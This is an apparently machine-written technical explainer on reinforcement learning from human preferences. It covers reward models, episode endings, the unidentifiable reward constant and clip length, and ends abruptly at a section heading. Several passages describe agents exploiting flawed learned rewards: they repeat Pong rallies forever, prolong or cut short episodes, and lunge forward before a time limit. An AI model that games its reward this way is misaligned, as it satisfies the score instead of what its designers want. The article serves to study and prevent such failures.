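# Reinforcement learning from human preferences: how episodes and clips are designed, and what the reward model learns from them

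## How comparisons of behaviour become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an artificial agent when nobody can write a good formula for what the agent should do. People pick the better of two pieces of the agent's behaviour. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving behaviour a numerical score, and the agent then practises until it scores well. Researchers who work on robots and games mostly call this preference-based reinforcement learning, while those who work on language models usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

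In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function determines how much it gets for each thing it does. This function is easy to write for chess but not for a robot that has to scramble an egg, and one that only roughly captures what people want often produces behaviour that scores well and still disappoints them. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they have no natural way to demonstrate walking for a machine with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Judging behaviour is often easier than writing a reward function or demonstrating the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person who gives this sort of guidance to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able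 to match it.

### A delivery robot on a grid

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a gate to a door across a courtyard of square paving stones, with a flower bed in between. The *state* is whatever about the current situation matters for deciding what to do. Here, it is which square the robot is on and whether it still has the parcel. In a video game, it might be the last few frames on the screen. The robot's *actions* are to move one square in any of four directions or to put the parcel down. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action.

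An *episode* is one run of the task from a start state to its end, and its *horizon* is the number of steps it contains. The designer can fix the horizon in advance, such as at 20 moves, or let it vary by ending the episode when the parcel reaches the door. Running the policy produces a *rollout*, a record of the states the robot passed through and the actions it took. A *segment* is a series of consecutive steps from a rollout, here four moves. A segment that a rater watches as video is called a *clip*. A *query* is a request for a rater to choose the better of two segments.

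### The training loop

The standard form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. It keeps two networks, a policy and a reward model, and improves them in turn:

1. Run the current policy and record the rollouts.
2. Cut segments of equal length from the rollouts and pair them up.
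3. Show each pair to a rater, who picks one clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
4. Adjust the reward model so that its scores predict the answers collected so far.
5. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's score for each step in place of a reward from the environment.
6. Go back to the start with the new policy, which now behaves differently and so gives the raters different things to look at.

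The 2017 system trained the agent, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model at the same time. The rate of queries was highest at the start and fell as training went on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy.

Step 5 saves human effort because the reward model can score every timestep without a person's help. The agents that played Atari games practised for 50 million timesteps, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

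### From a choice to a score

Fitting a network to answers like "the left one" requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and add the scores over all the steps of a segment $A$:

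$$\hat R(A)=\sum_{t\in A}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

This sum is the predicted *partial return* of the segment. The predicted probability that a rater prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$ is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

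A rater compares two clips of the delivery robot. In clip A, the robot moves towards the door, steps sideways to avoid the flower bed, and moves towards the door twice more. If the reward model currently scores these moves 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total is 3. In clip B, the robot goes straight on for four moves and tramples the flowers on the second, for scores of 1, −1, 1 and 1 and a total of 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. If A's total had been 2 higher than B's, the probability would have been 0.88, and if the totals had been equal, 0.5.

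The rater now answers, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction did. For a set $D$ of answered queries it is

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\in D}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ record the answer. If the rater chose A, then $\mu_A=1$ and $\mu_B=0$, and this query adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. Had the rater chosen B, it would have added −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training changes the network's weights so as to bring the total down. An answer of A therefore widens the gap between the clips, while an answer of B narrows it, and pushes nearly three times as hard because the prediction was further off.

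A tie goes into the data as half a vote for each clip, $\mu_A=\mu_B=0.5$. The loss for that query is lowest when the two sums are equal, so a tie pulls the clips' scores together. Christiano and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of the data, so those answers have no effect. Their instructions for a simulated pendulum told raters to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it had swung off the side of the screen. Not every method learns from ties. The loss that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use for robot tasks in *PrefO2O* has a term for each of the two preferences but none for indifference, so ties don't affect their reward model.

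Under this formula, adding 5 to the score of every step would leave every prediction unchanged, as long as both clips have the same length, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the scores to an average of zero before training the policy on them. The order of the steps doesn't affect the sum either, so trampling the flowers lowers it by the same amount at the start of a clip as at the end. Because only the sum enters the formula, an answer in favour of A does not show which move led to it. The network could fit that answer by raising its score for the sidestep or by lowering its score for the flower bed, and other comparisons are needed to distinguish these explanations.

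Raters also press the wrong key at some steady rate, however obvious the answer is. But under the plain formula, the worse clip has almost no chance of winning when the difference in score is very large. The 2017 system therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71, and it stops any prediction from rising above 0.95.

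### From whole runs to short clips

Researchers had trained agents from comparisons before 2017, on much smaller problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where the goal belongs to the swarm and nobody can say what reward a single robot should get. They built on their earlier *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate how good further policies would be. In *APRIL*, the expert compares each whole new run with the best run so far. The algorithm describes a run by the share of time the robot spends in each kind of sensor state, and learns a weight for each kind.

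Akrour and colleagues tested their method on two problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses over a simulated year of cancer treatment. It needed about 15 rankings to catch up with a rival method that started from an expert demonstration. The rankings came from a program that simulated a rater by applying a known criterion, such as tumour size plus toxicity at the end of the year. Each ranking gave one bit of information about a run that could last 1,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, noting that an expert may like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it.

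In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli tried much shorter pieces in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their queries showed 10 to 20 steps on three control tasks, and 300 on a bicycle simulator, where 300 steps lasted only a few seconds. Both pieces in a pair started from the same state, which makes the comparison clean but requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Again the rater was a program, which preferred whichever piece was closer to the behaviour of a hidden target policy. The method recovered the target policy on all four tasks, but the test was easy because the artificial rater was exactly the kind the method assumes.

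Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips that no longer had to start from the same state. One clip might show a robot in mid-stride and the other a robot already on its back. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and contractors who had read a short description of the task took 3 to 5 seconds to answer each query. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole runs, using less than ten times as much human time.

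The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human answers each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Every task had a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check the result. They also removed the usual episode endings, which can reveal what the task is. On the robot tasks, 700 answers brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. They were better than simulated ones for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had instructed raters to prefer a robot that stood upright.

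Results on Atari were more mixed. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and on Qbert the human-trained agent never got past the first level. On the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat one trained on the true score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which the score does not. These comparisons deserve some caution because the human-rated results rest on one run per task, and one of the authors did the rating for two of the robot tasks.

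Learning a task from comparisons is of no practical use in itself when the reward function is already known. The more important demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the authors made in under an hour. They had no reward function for a backflip and no clear idea how to write one.

### Language models and other current uses

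Robotics still uses the 2017 method. Wang and colleagues keep the same sum over steps and the same probability formula, but their system reuses preferences from earlier tasks so that a new task needs no human labels. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) applies preference learning to robot models that work from images and language, training them on ranked trajectories. Makers of image generators also use the approach. Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request and uses the ones they select as training data.

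The largest use of reinforcement learning from human preferences is in language models. The terms used for the delivery robot still apply, with some changes that Lambert sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt is the start state, and the language model is the policy. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the usual set-up treats the entire response as a single action. One prompt and one response make a complete episode with a horizon of one. The response does not lead to a further state, because the next prompt comes from a dataset.

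The rater usually compares two responses to the same prompt, so the shared starting state that Wilson and colleagues needed a special simulator for comes free. There is no sum over steps. As Lambert describes the common design, the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which reads off one score at the last token of the response. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, the loss for a query is

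$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

which is the earlier formula with one score in place of each sum. Scores of 3 and 2 again give 0.73.

Raters of text often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, and others force a choice. Even with an eight-point scale, developers have commonly reduced the answer to which response won. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response may not be correct, since both may be wrong and the label records only that one was better than the other.

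A robot policy typically starts untrained, while a language model already has most of its abilities and could lose them as it is trained to maximise the reward model's scores. Developers therefore subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values.

For the language models of 2026, this is one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models.

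In all these settings the reward model learns only from the comparisons. If no clip ever shows the delivery robot dropping its parcel, the network will still give a score to dropping it, but that score is a guess based on whatever else the network has learned, and the policy will train on it just as it would on a score supported by a thousand answers. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with Pong. When they collected all the simulated answers at the beginning of training, the clips came only from early, clumsy play. The reward model captured part of the game, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same rally indefinitely. The labels were accurate, but the reward model lacked comparisons from later play. Whoever designs the queries decides whether to include those comparisons.

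## Deciding when an episode ends

Ordinary reinforcement learning tasks often have a *variable horizon*, meaning that an episode ends when the agent succeeds or fails. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, and the episode ends when it reaches the top of the hill. In CartPole, a cart slides left and right to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls.

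Variable horizons make training faster. Without them, a robot that has fallen over and cannot get up would produce hundreds of steps in which its actions make no difference. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated rats, flies and stick insects to imitate reference movements, and resets the simulation when the animal's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the reference. This keeps unrecoverable states out of the training data, so the agent needs less data. Some tasks also have a natural end, such as when a robot has delivered its parcel.

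But these endings cause two problems when the agent learns its reward from people. The rule for ending an episode can reveal the task, so an agent may succeed without learning much from its raters. Comparisons of equal-length clips also don't show whether the agent should finish quickly or keep going as long as it can.

### How an ending gives away the goal

Suppose a CartPole agent receives +1 for every step, regardless of the pole's angle. The episode ends when the pole falls, so the agent learns to balance the pole to collect more reward. A MountainCar agent that receives −1 for every step, regardless of the car's position, learns to reach the top of the hill because that ends the episode and stops the penalties.

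*imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source library of methods for learning rewards and imitating demonstrations, including the 2017 preference method. According to its documentation, a method can solve both CartPole and MountainCar by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The designer supplies the rest of the information through the rule that ends an episode, which they had to know what success or failure looked like to write. Real tasks don't usually come with such a rule, so a good result on CartPole is weak evidence that a method can learn what people want.

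Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much an agent can learn from when episodes end, even if every step earns the same reward. They studied imitation learning, in which the reward comes from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. In GAIL, the method they examined, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert, and a common formula turns this into a reward of $-\log(1-D)$. They froze an untrained discriminator at $D=0.5$, which gives every step a reward of about 0.69. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, the agent could therefore earn more only by staying up longer. It reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and it beat an agent that copied the expert's actions directly.

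The same formula does harm on other tasks because its reward is never negative, so the agent gains by delaying the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal, in which stepping back once along the way earns over a third more than the expert's direct path. They also tried the formula on simulated robot-arm tasks where the arm had to finish as quickly as possible, and the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. Another common formula, $\log D$, is never positive, so it rewards ending the episode early, even by falling over. A third formula can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy agent, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to cut their episodes short.

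Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to the reward an agent gets after an episode ends. In theory, the agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave, and most programs implicitly give this state a reward of zero. The researchers instead let the discriminator learn a reward for it, so that ending an episode could be good or bad depending on what the expert did. With this change, their agent learned the robot-arm tasks.

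According to the documentation of the imitation library, this fix removes the bias towards one sign of reward but not the leak, so all methods can now exploit the ending equally well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises a different objection for tasks with more than one kind of ending, such as a maze where the agent can reach the goal or fall into lava. If both endings lead to the same absorbing state, and that state has a high learned reward, the agent is also rewarded for falling into lava.

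### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Endings would cause trouble even if they gave nothing away, because of the zero point that equal-length comparisons leave open. Take two segments, $A$ and $B$, of $k$ steps each, and add a constant $c$ to the score of every step. Each sum grows by $kc$, so the difference between them is

$$\big(\hat R(A)+kc\big)-\big(\hat R(B)+kc\big)=\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)$$

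The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so the original and shifted rewards have the same loss on every answer, and collecting more answers of this kind cannot distinguish them. If the segments had different lengths, $k_A$ and $k_B$, a term $c(k_A-k_B)$ would remain in the difference, and the answers would provide some information about $c$.

The policy, however, is trained to maximise its total reward over a whole episode. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the total for an episode of $T$ steps by $cT$, which favours long episodes if $c$ is positive and short ones if it is negative.

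Suppose the door is 3 moves away, each move scores −1, and the episode ends on arrival or after 10 moves. Going straight to the door scores −3 and wandering scores −10, so the best policy delivers the parcel. If we add 2 to the score of every move, going to the door scores 3 and wandering scores 10, so the best policy avoids the door. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't change. For example, two clips of two moves each scored −2 before the change and 2 after it, and the predicted probability of preferring either one is 0.5 in both cases.

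This problem can remain even if raters prefer clips in which the robot approaches the door, as real raters might. Suppose the reward model learns from these preferences to give 0.5 to a step towards the door and −0.5 to a step away. Going straight there in three steps scores 1.5, and stepping back and forth for 10 steps scores 0. Adding 2 to each step changes these scores to 7.5 and 20, so the policy no longer delivers the parcel, even though the model still ranks steps in the right order.

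A fixed horizon removes the harm because every episode then has the same $T$. Adding $c$ raises every total by the same $cT$, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. In the fixed version of the example, the robot waits at the door for the rest of its 10 moves, and waiting costs nothing under the original reward:

| Behaviour | Variable horizon, original reward | Variable horizon, 2 added per step | Fixed horizon, original reward | Fixed horizon, 2 added per step |
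|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | −3 | 3 | −3 | 17 |
| Wander for 10 moves | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

With a fixed horizon, going to the door scores 7 more than the alternative under both rewards. The constant is also harmless in the usual set-up for language models, where every episode is a single step, although response length causes other problems.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests that isolate this problem. The agent can move between two states until a 10-step limit, or enter a third state and end the episode early. Every step is worth +1 in one test, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. They ran an implementation of the 2017 preference method 15 times on each test, with a simulated rater that compared segments of equal length. In each test, all segments had the same true total reward, so the comparisons contained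 no information and the reward model kept whatever scores its random starting weights gave it. Some runs matched an expert and others did no better than chance.

Freire and colleagues also ran three implementations of GAIL. Two always prolonged the episode, and the third always ended it. Each would therefore do very well on one of the tests and very badly on the other, regardless of how well it learns from an expert.

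### What the remedies cost

To keep episode endings from leaking information about the task, Christiano and colleagues stopped ending robot episodes when the robot fell and instead penalized fallen positions. This penalty was part of the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn about it from comparisons. On the Atari games, they still reset the game when it ended but did not tell the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. When the rater was a program, they also added a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

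Without the ending rule, some of the raters' answers go towards teaching the agent something it would have learned from that rule. Episodes also continue after a failure, so the agent spends time in positions where it may have little left to learn.

Their other precaution, normalising the learned rewards to an average of zero, is harmless when the horizon is fixed. It would not make a variable horizon safe, because the average depends on which steps are in the data. Suppose a step on the paving is worth −1 and a step in the flower bed −3, and half of the robot's recorded steps are of each kind. The average is −2, so normalising changes the scores to +1 and −1. A robot that can end its episode at the door now scores higher by continuing to walk on the paving than by leaving.

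Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mention two other techniques that determine the constant. One passes the reward through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, and the other adds a penalty on large network weights. They note that the papers using these techniques, or normalisation, do not discuss the assumptions they make about the task. They also found no earlier work that justified a fixed horizon as a solution to the constant problem, although the practice was common.

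Their own stopgap gives the absorbing state a reward of exactly zero and adds segments in which the episode ends before the last step. This fixes the reward's zero point. For example, in one four-step clip, the delivery robot reaches the door on its third move and spends the fourth step in the absorbing state, for a total reward of −3. In another, it walks for all four steps, for a total of −4. The predicted probability that a rater chooses the first clip is 0.73. Adding 2 to the reward for every step except the absorbing one changes the totals to 3 and 4, and the probability drops to 0.27. The two reward functions now predict different choices, so the raters' answers can distinguish between them.

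Knox and colleagues tested what happens without these segments, using human raters recruited online. The task was a delivery on a grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for running into a sheep and a small penalty for most moves. They measured policies on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is what random moves achieve. When they removed the pairs containing early endings, the policy trained with the usual sum-of-rewards model scored −12.7, about the same as an agent that wanders without ever finishing. With those pairs included, the same model led to near-optimal policies every time, even when each reward function was learned from only a tenth of the answers. Simulated raters on 100 random grids gave a similar but smaller effect. A regret-based model of how people choose does not have the constant problem and scored 0.999 without the extra pairs.

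The stopgap forces a fixed horizon, in this case an infinite one, and assumes that time after the ending is worth zero, which no rater has confirmed. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that can start on other valuable work once it has finished. Its time after the ending is worth more than zero, and people may consider this when they compare clips. Continuing the episode and asking raters about what they see avoids hard-coding the zero, but the raters then need to know how to judge a robot standing still at a door.

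The *imitation* library takes a stricter line. By default it stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, a related method called AIRL or the preference method on a task whose episodes vary in length. Users can switch the check off, and the documentation of imitation lists three cases in which that may be reasonable:

- The user is studying the bias itself, for instance by comparing fixed and variable versions of a task.
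- The run only checks that the software works.
- The ending rule is trivial and the task is hard, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over.

In the Rubik's cube case, the ending still helps the agent, and according to the documentation, researchers should disclose this prominently. I expect many practical robot tasks to be similar.

### True endings and time limits

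When an episode stops, even at a fixed horizon, the learning algorithm has to either count future reward or treat it as zero. Many algorithms keep a *value estimate* $\hat v(s)$ of the total reward still to come from state $s$. They update it towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

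Reaching the door or falling over is a true ending, and nothing follows it. A time limit often has nothing to do with the task, because the designer has merely cut the rollout short so that the agent can practise from more starting points. Had the rollout continued, more reward would have followed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose the target

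$$\text{target}=\begin{cases}r & \text{at a true ending}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut-off}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. They tested this on Hopper with its ordinary hand-written reward, training on episodes of at most 200 steps and then letting the robot hop for up to a million. Their agent reached the million-step limit seven times in 40 training runs. The best run of an agent that treated the cut-off as a true ending lasted 7,238 steps.

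Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a race to cover the most ground in 300 steps. Nothing after the limit counts, so the target at the last step is just $r$, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise a state looks the same with 200 steps left as with 2, and the agent's value estimate averages over the different times remaining. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which jumping gives a reward of +1 and each step after the jump gives −1. The best strategy is to jump on the last step, which an agent without a clock cannot learn. On a 300-step Hopper task, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which helps in a race but is a poor way to walk.

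Older programs used the same "done" signal whether an episode truly ended or was cut off. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* describes the two signals that replaced it, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off. The robot simulator mjlab lets users set whether the time limit is part of the task, and by default it treats the limit as an artificial cut-off. For tasks with a real deadline, SB3 Contrib's *Gym Wrappers* include one that adds the remaining time to the agent's observations.

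If the algorithm treats a time-limit cut-off as a true ending, the arbitrary constant in a learned reward can again affect what the policy learns. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 100 to the value of carrying on forever, but only 1 to the value of a step that ends the episode. Suppose every episode is cut off after 200 steps and the agent has no clock. Treating the cut-off as a true ending then gives states that the agent usually reaches late too low a value when the constant is positive, and too high a value when it is negative.

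### Converting a task and testing for leaks

To give a task a fixed horizon, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. List every condition that stops an episode, and separate the true endings from the time limits.
2. Decide what happens after each true ending. The simplest choice is to let the simulation run on, as Gleave and colleagues did for Hopper, Ant and Walker, so that a fallen robot stays on the floor unless it can get up. Where there is nothing left to simulate, the agent can enter an absorbing state or start again without being told.
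3. Choose one length for all episodes, long enough for a slow but competent agent to finish.
4. Remove other clues to the reward. seals, a set of test tasks from the same group as *imitation*, hides scores that appear on the screen as well as episode endings.
5. Include clips from after the old ending in the queries, and tell raters how to judge them. Without such clips, the reward model can only guess what waiting at the door is worth.
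6. Set the signal at the time limit to "truncated", or give the agent a clock if the limit belongs to the task.

The seals code includes one tool for absorbing states and another for hidden resets. After an episode ends, the absorbing-state tool ignores the agent's actions and, by default, repeats the final observation, so raters would see a frozen picture. The hidden-reset tool discards the final observation by default and shows the agent the start of the next episode instead, so the reward model's training data might never include the parcel's arrival. An optional setting keeps the final observation and adds a dummy step before the reset, but the agent's step count then differs from the simulator's. Hidden resets can also encourage failure, because they return a stuck robot to the start without penalty. A penalty that raters can see and judge, such as a visible crash, reduces this risk.

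Researchers can test whether episode endings reveal the goal by training one agent on a reward of +1 for every step and another on −1, using the original version of the task and several random seeds. They can then compare both with an agent that acts at random, using the true reward if there is one and human judgments of the videos if not. If either agent does much better than the random one, it is learning part of the task from when episodes end. Kostrikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a frozen discriminator. Their result implies that a Hopper agent trained from preferences with variable-length episodes should get little credit for the first third of the expert's score.

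The same test is worth repeating after the conversion, because a constant reward now gives every policy the same total and training on it should not produce competent behaviour. If it reliably does, the most likely causes are an ending that the designer missed or code that treats the time limit as a true ending. The designer can check the learning code more quickly with Freire and colleagues' pair of small tasks, but the results of individual runs matter more than the average, since a method that guesses the sign at random will succeed on some runs and fail on others. If the designer keeps variable endings, a method trained on human comparisons has to beat the better of the two constant-reward scores.

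## Clip length and what raters can judge

Once every episode has the same length, the designer has to decide how much of an episode to show a rater at a time. A single frame of the delivery robot shows which square it is on, but not which way it is going. Half a second might show one sideways move, which could be a mistake or the start of a detour around the flower bed. Eight seconds would show the whole detour, but the rater would have to watch two such clips and might miss the moment when a wheel crushes a flower.

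### How the 2017 team chose a length

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for the robot tasks and 1.7-second clips for the Atari games. The robot clips contained 15 to 60 timesteps, depending on the task. A rater's effort depends on a clip's length in seconds, while the reward model has to divide the rater's answer among the timesteps.

Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by looking at how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, so making the clips even shorter saved little time. With longer clips, judging time rose roughly linearly with length. The team tried to pick the shortest length in the linear range. They reported only an overall average judging time, so readers can't check where that range began or whether it differed between tasks.

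They also found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, so doubling the length made each answer less than twice as useful.

On the robot tasks, with 700 simulated answers per run, single frames did much worse than clips. The researchers concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The rater was a program that knew the true reward, so the poor results reflect how little the reward model learns from comparing single steps, not confusion on the rater's part. A person would also have to guess how the robot was moving, so human answers about single frames would probably be even less useful. The researchers didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames, but they found that longer clips of the games were often easier to compare because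 they gave more context.

Even 1.7 seconds may have been too short for Qbert, in which the player jumps between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human-trained agent failed to get past the first level because short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. Agents trained on simulated answers eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. But there was only one human-trained run, and the failure could also have come from contractors disagreeing with each other or working at uneven rates. Timing raters would not have shown whether the clips were too short, because people can answer quickly and still be wrong.

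Raters can also get context from outside the clip. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before rating it, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They were told to judge only what they saw, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) tested how much such preparation helps, using paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. On a simulated driving task, workers who saw five examples with an expert's analysis were more accurate than workers who had only a task description. When the researchers also checked workers against a small set of expert answers and discarded unreliable labels, accuracy rose further, to 98% agreement with the experts. Better instructions may therefore be a less expensive way to reduce raters'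 mistakes than longer clips.

### What people miss in longer clips

Longer clips contain more details for raters to overlook. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied videos of complete episodes, up to 8 seconds long, in which a robot arm picks up one of six cans and puts it in a bin. They first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs on an interface modelled on the one from 2017. This took only about 15 minutes on average, but some participants found it boring and exhausting. One failed to notice a can bumping against the table. Another at first believed that the robot must not knock a can over, but changed his priorities when he saw it pick up a fallen one.

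The researchers then built an interface, also called FARPLS, with four kinds of help:

- Buttons replay key moments in a loop, such as collisions or the point where the robot picks up the can.
- Charts show the feature on which each run differs most from the average, which may be something that is hard to see in a video, such as contact force.
- The first pairs come from different clusters of runs, so that raters see the range of behaviour before they have to make fine distinctions.
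- After about every ten pairs, the program repeats an earlier one. It encourages raters who give the same answer as before and suggests a break to those who don't.

Lyu and colleagues tested FARPLS on 42 new people, half of whom used it while the other half used a plain interface. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. People using FARPLS gave the same answer on 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for those using the plain interface. They also took 39% longer, 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. The two groups' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly.

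These results show that the FARPLS group was more consistent, but not that its answers were more accurate. The buttons and charts may also have steered raters towards features the designers considered important. Since the experiment tested all four kinds of help together, it cannot show which worked. It does suggest that designers shouldn't rely on raters' impressions of how well they judged. Both groups were about equally confident, and they gave nearly the same answer when asked if they might have overlooked details, even though one group was clearly less consistent.

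Finding every mistake in a video takes far longer than choosing between two clips. *RoboGaze* (2026) is an AI system that looks for errors in computer-generated robot videos. To test it, its developers had people mark every visible failure in 914 clips lasting 5 to 149 seconds. For each failure, the annotators recorded its start and end to a tenth of a second, wrote a description and rated its severity. They watched each clip once to understand it and again to find possible failures, then reviewed each failure at reduced speed.

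One pass took about 24 times the length of the video, or 4 minutes for a 10-second clip. Longer clips took more time, and the 14% that ran for more than 40 seconds took up nearly half of the labelling time. The whole effort took 456 hours. By contrast, the 2017 contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to judge a pair of clips that together contained about 3 seconds of footage. The RoboGaze figure is a better guide to how long people need to identify where in a clip something went wrong.

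### Little evidence from human raters

No study since 2024 appears to have had people compare the same agent's behaviour at several clip lengths. Recent experiments with human raters have mostly stayed close to the 2017 length. *CLARIFY* (2025) used 1.5-second clips throughout. *STAIR* (2025) used 1-second clips when raters judged which robot did better and 2-second clips when they judged whether two robots were at the same stage of a task, so its results don't show the effect of length. In both studies the researchers acted as the raters. They already knew the tasks and probably needed less context than a newcomer would.

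Most published comparisons of clip length use simulated raters, which never get tired or misread a scene. These comparisons can show how length affects the reward model's training, but not when a clip becomes too short for a person to understand or too long to watch carefully.

The closest human evidence comes from RoboGaze, whose developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a clip contained a failure, kappa fell steadily with length:

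| Clip length | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.77 |
| 15 to 40 seconds | 0.71 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 0.67 |
| Over 80 seconds | 0.63 |

In longer clips, annotators also agreed less on when failures happened. But the longest clips came mainly from two-armed robots, which may be harder to judge. Even the shortest group includes clips several times longer than the 2017 clips, so the table cannot show whether 1-second clips are better than 2-second ones.

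Raters may not watch all of a long clip. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pairs of AI-generated pieces of music with a median length of 30 seconds. The median listening time was 13.5 seconds, and it was only weakly correlated with the length of the piece (0.28). If people treat robot videos the same way, their answers will reflect only the part they watched, but the reward model will be trained as if they covered every step of the clip. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, keeps its voting buttons locked until both videos have played for 10 seconds, which prevents early votes but doesn't stop people from looking away.

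Two studies from medicine and psychology suggest that the clips raters agree on most are not always the most representative. In *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, reviewers scored surgeons' skill from full recordings of operations and from 4-minute edited versions. They agreed more on the edited versions, possibly because they fast-forwarded through the full recordings and missed different things. Average scores did not differ significantly, but the paper cites two other studies in which scores from edited videos matched full-length or live assessments poorly. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* compared behaviour in short excerpts with that in the full session. The match was weakest for 1-minute excerpts and strongest for 4-minute ones.

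When a recording is too long to watch, developers can select parts of it instead of cutting it to a fixed length. *PlaylistEval* (2026) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about very long videos. An AI model picked out the moments relevant to the question and to each sentence of the answers, so raters didn't have to watch everything. Each worker's median time was still between 7 and 11 minutes, and the raters relied on the model to find the right moments.

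### A pilot study for choosing the length

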